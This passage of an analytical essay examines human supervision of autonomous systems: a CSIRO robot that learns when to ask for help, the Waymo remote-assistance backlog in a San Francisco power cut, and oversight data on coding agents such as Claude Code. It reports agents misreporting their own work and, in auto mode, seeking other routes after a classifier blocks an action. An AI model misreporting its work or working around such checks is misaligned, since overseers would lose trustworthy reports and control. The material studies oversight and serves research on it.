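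The comparison with the unaided robot looks weaker still. It adds a fourth group but again has 96 error degrees of freedom, which implies that the robot ran alone only once in each tunnel. In Brisbane, two unaided runs on the same course yielded seven and 14 objects.

The difference in timing may still be real. It fits the reasons participants gave, and years of watching a robot recover probably taught people something. The design is also useful for measuring the first link, because nobody's commands could change what the robot did before they stepped in. But participants never saw the result of their waypoint, so we can't tell from the study whether a novice's early command leads to another one. An experienced user who knew she had only one intervention may also have waited longer to use it than she would in a real search.

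Most survey participants preferred help to start with a request from the robot. Jiang and colleagues say this preference was especially strong among novices, and they recommend fewer prompts for experts. But the effect of expertise was not statistically significant, so the survey gives little support for treating the two groups differently.

Asking people to rate their own ability wouldn't help a robot choose its helpers. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced users 6.8, and intermediate users only 4.2, even though intermediate users' help was much more useful than novices'.

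### Teaching a robot when to ask

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) wanted to spare people from constantly monitoring a robot that might do something irreversible, such as pushing an object off a table. Their method learns to recognise and avoid such situations and calls a person only when necessary. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) let a learning agent request help in simulated control tasks and report that this greatly reduced experts' monitoring effort.

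However, a robot may be stuck where its operator can't help or is likely to make things worse. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, therefore trained a robot to consider both how well it was doing alone and how useful help would be. They used records from the simulated-tunnel study, which was part of a CSIRO project to collect examples of operators stepping in. CSIRO's *Learning from Human-Collaborator Actions* describes the project.

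At each moment the robot either carries on or asks for help. Its program receives a short history of the robot's speed, movement, explored area and time since its last request, along with a series of local maps that show how hard the nearby ground is to cross. A history is more useful than a single reading because a robot that has just stopped to plan can look the same at that moment as one that has been stuck for a minute.

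A neural network uses these inputs to make two estimates, each between 0 and 1. The first is how much progress the robot would make alone. The researchers calculated the training values for this estimate from periods when the robot was driving itself, excluding periods when it was following a person's waypoint. The second is how much an intervention would help, judged by how much the explored area grew after past interventions.

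A third output predicts the total future reward for asking for help and for carrying on alone, and the robot chooses the option with the higher prediction. The two estimates don't trigger requests directly, but learning to make them during training helps the network pick out the information that matters. In practice, the robot asked most often when it expected little progress alone, and in those cases it asked more often when it expected help to work.

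### What the robot is rewarded for

The robot gains a point for each step on which it explores something new and loses a point otherwise. If it asks, an operator responds and the explored area grows by ΔA square metres, it earns

reward = 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−ΔA))

| Result of a request | Reward |
|---|---|
| Operator helps, robot explores 3 more square metres | 10.5 |
| Operator helps, robot explores 1 more square metre | 8.3 |
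| Operator helps, robot explores nothing new | −1 |
| No help comes, robot stays stuck | 1 |
| No help comes, robot makes progress anyway | −1 |

The value in the first row is already close to the maximum of 11, so the robot has almost no reason to choose a request that opens up a new tunnel over one that gets it round a corner.

The formula also compares the area before and after the help, rather than with and without it, so a robot that was about to recover anyway can ask, receive a waypoint and earn eight or ten points. To check whether help made a difference, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 moments from the simulation twice, once with an intervention and once without. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). This supports the idea that requests are worth making on average, but the reward still doesn't penalise unnecessary requests that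 the operator answers.

The fourth row could lead a robot to keep asking a busy operator for help. A stuck robot whose operator ignores its request earns a point for having asked, and nothing in the reward discourages it from asking again. In the simulations, programmed users answered every request at once, so this problem could not arise. On the slalom course, people who had heard more warnings responded more slowly to the latest one.

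In those simulations, the learned requests led to more exploration than a simple rule that sent an alert whenever the robot stopped moving or exploring. The explored area rose from 190 to 217 square metres with novice-like helpers, and from 199 to 232 with expert-like helpers. A simpler learning method, which considers only the immediate result of each request, achieved more than half of the improvement in both cases, reaching 206 and 224 square metres.

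### Three sessions with a real robot

Jiang and colleagues then had 20 people, mostly novices, supervise a real Spot as it explored an outdoor course with the underground navigation software. Participants could place waypoints whenever they liked. At the same time, they checked pictures of objects the robot had detected, accepting or rejecting each label, so they could not watch the robot continuously.

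Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order. One had no alerts. In another, the simple rule sent an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, the robot used what it had learned in simulation.

| Average per session | No alerts | Simple rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
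| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Time to recover after an alert (s) | none | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With learned requests, the robot explored significantly more ground than in either of the other conditions, and people reported a significantly lower workload. Recovery time did not differ significantly.

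Compared with having no alerts, the simple rule produced about two thirds of the total fall in workload but only a quarter of the gain in area explored. Almost any alert apparently eased the operators' workload, while the robot's exploration seems to have depended more on the timing of the alerts.

The learned requests mostly reduced the number of unsuccessful alerts. Multiplying the averages gives about nine unsuccessful alerts per session with the simple rule and four with the learned requests, while successful alerts fell from about eight to nearly seven. The comparison somewhat favors the learned requests, because an alert counted as successful if progress followed before the next alert. With fewer alerts, each had an average of 56 seconds to succeed instead of 35.

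The robot had some help in every session, so the experiment doesn't show that the supervisors made it explore more than it would have alone. The result for novices in the simulated tunnels is a reason not to assume that they did.

### How a request can replace watching

Without alerts, an operator has to keep checking whether her robot is stuck, and most checks find nothing wrong. The robot already measures its own progress, so it can take over some of this checking and let her concentrate on the pictures until it requests help. Participants said that alerts reduced their need for continuous monitoring, particularly when they were busy. The researchers didn't record where people looked, so the only evidence for this change is the participants' own accounts. Participants in the Aalborg experiment likewise reported moving their attention from the map to the alerts.

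The more faults the robot's requests catch, the less often the operator should look at it. In the earlier formula, the best interval between looks grows with the square root of the time between faults. If requests catch three quarters of the faults, she has to find only a quarter as many herself, and the best interval doubles. An operator who used to look every 10 seconds can then look every 20. Over ten minutes, she looks 30 times instead of 60 and answers about 11 requests, so she turns to the robot about 41 times. With a rule that caught just as many faults but raised 17 alerts, she would turn to it 47 times.

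Requests matter more when there are several robots. In the Spot experiment, each robot working with learned requests would need help about every 56 seconds and take 11 seconds to recover. If the operator were busy throughout each recovery, the fan-out formula gives 56 / 11, or about five robots per operator. For the simple rule, it gives 35 / 14, or two and a half. Neither estimate allows time for checking pictures or for robots that ask for help at the same moment. Jiang and colleagues leave the problem of robots competing for an operator's attention to future work.

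### Less work with the same trust

Trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions even though workload fell, and this may be the experiment's most useful result. People may have turned to other work because they expected the robot to call them, without needing to think it more capable. Zahedi and Sreedharan's planner, by contrast, reduced monitoring by raising the supervisor's trust, so she might stop watching a robot that didn't deserve that trust.

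They would also have been wrong to think the robot more capable. The same Spot used the same navigation software in all three sessions and was just as likely to get stuck, and only its requests changed. A well-calibrated supervisor should have kept the same opinion of its driving but relied more on the robot to report when it was in trouble.

This finding needs some caution because, with 20 participants, the study could easily have missed a half-point change in the trust score. It also measured trust in the robot, but a person who looks away relies on the alerts as well. That person could trust the alerts too much while still judging the robot's driving accurately. Participants rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful, even though one was wrong much more often.

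Relying too much on the robots' requests for help would matter most for failures that don't slow the robot down. The reward counts explored area and has no penalty for damage, so a Spot walking briskly through long grass is making good progress by that measure until it falls. The operator in Brisbane saw that danger because he happened to be watching.

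## Driverless taxis and remote staff in a power cut

Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs driverless taxis in American cities, and nobody watches them continuously. When a car could use advice, it sends a request to a pool of remote staff, much as CSIRO's robot learned to do. A small pool can serve a large fleet this way as long as the requests arrive at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many of the city's traffic lights, and many cars sent requests within a short time.

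### Giving advice and driving

Waymo's remote staff answer questions and make suggestions. They do simple tasks, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean, and also suggest paths around obstacles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the car can use or reject the advice. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride across it.

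A remote driver, by contrast, steers and brakes from a distance, so even a short delay in the video can be dangerous. Waymo says it has never used remote driving on the road. Its closest equivalent is a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 mph, which Waymo says they have used only in training. Tesla lets its staff take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

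Under this arrangement, the staff almost never monitor the cars, and nearly all their commands are replies to the cars' requests. How often they send commands therefore depends on how often the cars send requests, as long as the staff can keep up.

Advice from remote staff can still determine what a car does. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car could reject advice, but it relied on incorrect information from a remote worker.

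### The evening of 20 December

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that they should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that Saturday, but the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog, and delayed answers added to the congestion.

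*Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report published in Cyprus Mail, gives the same explanation but takes it from Waymo, so it isn't independent evidence of the cause. The report also describes videos of cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on, which independently support the claim that cars stood still and held up traffic.

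Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a January filing that some traffic signals had failed by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble with them at first. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars rose well above their usual level and answers took longer. The cars were designed to wait for an answer, so some stayed at the intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

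A Waymo manager told city supervisors that the blackout's scale and the cars' caution at unlit signals together caused the problem, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The surge began at about sunset. Unlit signals may be harder for a car to recognise at night, but Waymo hasn't given this as a cause.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help under the commission's definition. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports these stops as more than 1,500 cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The figures also can't give a failure rate at unlit signals, because a car that waited for five minutes and then crossed may appear in both totals.

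### How the backlog grows

Waymo hasn't published how many requests arrived or how quickly staff answered them, so the figures here are illustrative. Ten staff who each answer a request in 30 seconds can handle 20 requests a minute. If 30 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After 10 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next request will take five minutes to be answered.

The backlog can't grow at this rate forever, because a waiting car doesn't send another request. Suppose the 30 requests a minute come from a fleet of 900 cars. When 300 cars are waiting, the remaining 600 send only 20 requests a minute, the most the staff can handle.

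| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting if requests stay at 30 a minute | Cars waiting if waiting cars send no new requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 85 |
| 30 | 300 | 190 |
| 60 | 600 | 259 |

This is an unwelcome balancing loop. The queue levels off only because a third of the fleet is standing still, and by then each new request takes 15 minutes to answer.

Waiting cars can also block other cars, which may then need help from the staff to get past. In the example, one extra request a minute for every 30 waiting cars would be enough to cancel the balancing effect, and the backlog would keep growing by 10 a minute.

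Some evidence suggests this could have happened. Images from that Saturday showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. Staff might have to move one car before another can leave, which is difficult if they deal with each car separately. Waymo also lists congestion and stationary vehicles among the causes of the two-minute stops. But nobody has published figures showing that blocked cars sent more requests, so this part of the loop remains a plausible guess.

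### Blocked streets and a second queue

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. A stopped Waymo car also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency believes its records miss many incidents because its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork.

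People trying to get the cars moved also had to queue. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's first-responder hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

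Most of the reports came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Cars already on the road still had to park or return to a depot, and a backlog of requests takes time to clear. In the example, ten staff would need another 13 minutes to help the 259 waiting cars, even if no more requests arrived. Some people may also have reported cars that had stopped earlier.

But the backlog doesn't explain every blocked street. The first firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, and found a Waymo car blocking traffic there. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and more staff wouldn't have helped any car that couldn't connect to them.

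The city and the company also disagree about how often emergency crews had to move cars themselves. Waymo knows of two such cases, while SFMTA found at least four. According to Waymo, its own crews or tow trucks retrieved another 62 cars.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo says it can now mark a region as blacked out. This gives cars there more information about the unlit signals, so they send fewer requests. An internal alert also warns the company when requests about unlit signals suddenly rise. Waymo says it has also improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED reported that at a city hearing in March 2026 its representative couldn't say how many people it had added. He also wouldn't commit to connecting the cars' software to the city's "avoid the area" notices.

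The alert could matter a great deal, because extra help is much more effective early on. In the example with 900 cars, five more staff at the start would prevent the backlog. If they arrived an hour later, about 95 cars would still be waiting half an hour after that. Halving the cars' requests at that same point would leave about 39 waiting.

When cars send fewer requests, staff also have fewer chances to catch a mistake. Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and it hasn't published how often staff told a car not to cross. If the checks prevented one dangerous crossing in every 1,000, dropping 5,000 checks would allow five dangerous crossings. If staff nearly always approved what the car was about to do, the checks mostly caused delay.

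Where a car waits also matters. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says a truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if its request went unanswered. A taxi that waited at the kerb would still delay its passenger, but it would not block an ambulance behind it. Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park when it suspended the service, but the streets were congested by then.

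Another company, Zoox, says it tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer taxis available when necessary. This is a deliberate balancing loop, in which busy staff lead to fewer taxis on the road and so to fewer requests for help. It would work best when requests rise gradually, because taxis already on the road may still need help.

No published test shows whether Waymo's changes would prevent another backlog. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reported in July 2026 that traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions in power outages had brought the cars under public scrutiny. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that in November several cars caused jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets, and that Waymo paused its service.

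Less than a week later, Waymo agreed to pause service before the next storm arrived, according to St. Clair (2026), in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*. Neither report says whether remote staff were overloaded. Pausing in advance prevents a queue from forming, but riders have no service in the meantime. Pausing before a power cut is much harder because power cuts come without a forecast.

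### Seventy staff and an unknown number of requests

In February 2026, Waymo disclosed that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per worker. Again assuming 30-second answers, the fan-out formula implies that this is enough staff if each car needs help no more than about once every 21 minutes.

But the formula treats the cars as independent, and in a power cut they all face the same problem. If each of the 829 cars in San Francisco had sent a request every five minutes, staff would have received about 166 a minute. All 70 staff could have answered only 140 a minute, even if everyone had the right training and no other city needed help.

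Regulators and legislators have asked for figures on stalled cars and remote help. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo refused at a January hearing to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later. In February, Markey asked seven companies how often their cars needed remote help, and all seven refused to say.

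| Quantity | What Waymo has made public |
|---|---|
| Remote staff on duty | About 70 worldwide (February 2026) |
| Unlit signals crossed on 20 December | More than 7,000 |
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593, from all causes |
| Requests per mile or per trip | No figure; Waymo says the rate has fallen |
| Requests during the power cut | No figure; well above normal from about 5 p.m. |
| Time to answer a request | "A matter of seconds" on average; no figure for the power cut |
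| Share of answers that changed a car's plan | No figure |
| Length and location of each stop | Confidential |
| Extra staff available for a surge | No figure |

The figures in the table are Waymo's own. The city's incident reports independently show that cars blocked streets, but they can't show how many requests were waiting.

Waymo also told Markey that cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests themselves before anyone answers. This seems to conflict with its filing to the commission, which describes cars waiting at unlit signals until staff replied. The statements could both be true if most requests are minor and unlit signals are an exception. In that case, the overall share of requests that cars resolve themselves would be a poor guide to how the system copes with a power cut.

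Markey's inquiry didn't cover Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and the company later closed. The companies' 2026 answers therefore don't show how many remote staff Cruise had or how often its cars needed them.

Much of the political debate has concerned where the staff work. About half of Waymo's are in the Philippines, and Representative Buddy Carter asked the transport department to investigate this, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The extra tenth of a second may matter when traffic changes quickly, but it can't explain why cars stood at intersections for minutes.

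Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Reuters that the government should make sure companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. A California law addressed the hotline queue by requiring companies, from July 2026, to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. An operator who answers in time may still be unable to move the car.

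Waymo could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing the time of each request and each answer between 4 and 8 p.m. on 20 December, and the car's position. Researchers could then see whether cars stuck behind other waiting cars sent more requests than cars on clear streets, and so whether the backlog was itself causing more requests.

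## Coding agents: supervision that changes with experience

Coding agents are software, not robots, but their logs record far more human supervision than any of the robot experiments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, while the experiment with CSIRO's Spot robot had 20 people.

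Developers work with Claude Code in turns. A developer types a request, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. At the time of the study, it also stopped for permission before each action by default. Developers could answer these permission requests one by one or switch on automatic approval.

### Approving less and interrupting more

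People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions ran it with full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions.

The first figure is a share of sessions, and the second is a share of turns. A typical session has about four turns, according to a later Anthropic report. If each turn is equally likely to be interrupted, the share of sessions with at least one interruption rises from about 19% to 31%.

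Both figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February 2026 must have averaged about five a day, weekends included, so these "experienced" users are very heavy users with at most five months' practice.

Approving less and interrupting more can be parts of the same strategy. A developer who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she seldom needs to interrupt. If she turns on automatic approval and then sees the agent editing the wrong file, she has to interrupt to stop it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in. An interruption is a sign that somebody was watching that turn, but the logs don't record whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns without one.

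The switch to automatic approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise either. Suppose people interrupt at one fixed rate in manual sessions and another in automatic ones, and only the mix of sessions changes with experience. To get averages of 5% and 9%, they would have to interrupt 1% of turns in manual sessions and 21% in automatic ones:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

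This assumes that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. A gap that wide seems unlikely, but separate interruption rates for each kind would be a better test than this calculation.

### Other reasons the rates could rise

Some of the change may come from which users keep using the agent. For example, suppose 20 of 100 new users always use automatic approval and the other 80 never do. If all 20 keep using the agent but only 30 of the 80 do, the share of users with automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% without anybody changing their habits.

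Settings also matter, because manual approval was the default and new users who wanted automatic approval had to find it first. Anthropic acknowledges this but says the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". Nobody measured trust, and the model of the 24 search robots had the same weakness.

Anthropic points out that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, shows that between October 2025 and April 2026 the estimated value of an average session rose by 27%, and the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. People who signed up in the autumn could not reach 750 sessions until months later, when both the work and the agent had changed.

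Longer turns could also raise the interruption rate, since they give people more to object to. In the same report, each request led to about 12 actions when the user seemed expert at the task and about five when the user seemed a novice. If experienced users resemble those experts and new users resemble the novices, experienced users would interrupt more often per turn but less often per action, at about 0.75 times per 100 actions compared with once per 100 for new users. The comparison is rough, because Claude judged people's expertise from the transcripts, and someone can know a task well without having used the agent many times.

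These findings are compatible with the simulated-tunnel study, in which experienced robot operators intervened later than novices, because that study measured when people intervened, not how often.

### Who stops first

In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

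*SWE-chat*, an independent study by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), found that people interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification, the reverse of Anthropic's finding. The researchers collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while people interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code it wrote. The researchers call its rate of clarification requests "much lower" than the rate Anthropic reported.

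The two studies may count different things. Baumann and colleagues seem to count how often the agent used a special tool for asking questions, which would miss a question typed at the end of an ordinary reply, whereas Anthropic had Claude interpret the sessions. The people studied also differ. SWE-chat covers early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of its sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. The dataset also misses sessions in which the developer abandoned all the agent's work, and some of those sessions probably ended with an interruption.

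Interruptions are a small part of how developers correct an agent. In SWE-chat, people objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it. Half of all turns lasted no more than about 20 seconds, so people could usually wait for the agent to finish without losing much time.

People also interrupt when nothing has gone wrong. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in another 14%, people either had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. A rising interruption rate is therefore poor evidence of falling trust.

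The agent's behaviour affects what people tell it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer's objection revealed a problem. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of them, misread what the developer wanted in 27% and misreported its own work in 23%. Some episodes fell into more than one category. False reports are a particular problem for supervisors, because an agent that wrongly claims to have finished looks much like one that has.

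Developers had explicitly asked for the correction in 91% of the episodes where the logs showed that the problem was resolved. But only 9% of episodes had a logged resolution, and the method couldn't detect mistakes that an agent corrected before anyone complained, so the 91% figure doesn't mean that agents rarely fix their own mistakes.

Anthropic's figures for its own staff seem to show the opposite trend from those for experienced users. Between August and December 2025, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These interventions are probably not the same as interruptions, since at 9% of turns, a session would need 60 turns to produce 5.4 interruptions. The decline could be a balancing loop, in which better results gave people less reason to step in. Being left alone may also have helped the agent finish its work.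 The figures can't separate these two effects.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, Claude Code would stop asking for permission before each action in new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, a second AI model called a classifier checks actions instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Enterprise customers could still choose for themselves, though Anthropic planned to change their default too.

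One reason it gave was that users approved 97% of permission requests, which suggested that many were clicking without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, had reported a rate of 93% and described "approval fatigue".

The approval rate alone can't show whether a developer reviews requests carefully. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 requests are bad. A careful developer refuses exactly those 30. Another developer doesn't read the requests and refuses 30 at random, so she lets about 29 of the bad ones through. Both approve 97% of requests. A developer may also approve requests out of habit when they are safe, and whether that is careless or sensible is the same dispute as the one over complacency.

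The 97% also covers only the requests that people still saw, and it's unclear whose approvals it reflects. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

However, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Similarly, in SWE-chat, the tool call that presents a finished plan made up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Some of those interruptions may be rejected plans. A plan is probably easier to judge than a shell command, and rejecting it early saves more work.

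Anthropic's best evidence for habit is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the slower responses to repeated warnings on the slalom course.

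The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so developers on real projects may be more careful. The people who reached 50 requests may also have been clicking quickly from the start, which could explain part of the decline. And Anthropic was comparing its own product with the alternative it wanted to replace. Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

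Independent survey evidence also suggests that approval has become a habit for many developers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, and the difference was not significant. Checking the code and checking the actions seem to be separate habits, which matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

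The survey also found that people who gave agents more autonomy tended to examine permission requests less closely, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they used more safeguards instead. This weakens the idea that people who approve less make up for it by watching more closely, although 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The answers are self-reported, and 79% of respondents used Claude Code, which changed its default while the survey was running.

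### What the default does to the agent's work

Permission requests limit how long an agent can work alone. Suppose a developer checks on an agent every five minutes. In manual mode, if the agent needs approval after every 30 seconds of work, it works for 30 seconds and then waits four and a half minutes. In auto mode, it works for the full five minutes, but if it has misunderstood the task, the developer finds five minutes of wasted work instead of 30 seconds.

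The default therefore directly changes the conditions the agent works under. How long it works uninterrupted no longer depends on how quickly someone clicks, and when an action is blocked, it usually looks for another way to proceed. It goes back to asking a person to approve each action only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The classifier mainly screens for dangerous actions, which aren't the main reason developers step in. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. A developer reading a permission request for a harmless command might still notice that the agent was working on the wrong problem, but in auto mode she has to notice this without being prompted.

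Anthropic reports that the change also makes the agent safer. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. They may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. The lack of random assignment also affects the company's claim that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes for review.

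Anthropic said in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for developers who read every request carefully. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that the company still advises people to personally review high-risk changes, such as those to production systems.

Developers can approve fewer actions without supervising less. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers' oversight begins when they configure the agent and plan the work. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers hand routine checks, especially code review, to other agents, but keep some of the work themselves so that they still understand what is going on. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the ten supervision activities listed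 very or extremely demanding.

The new default also makes the February study hard to repeat. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Beginners who have never opened the settings now let the agent run without approving each action, which only experienced users commonly did before.
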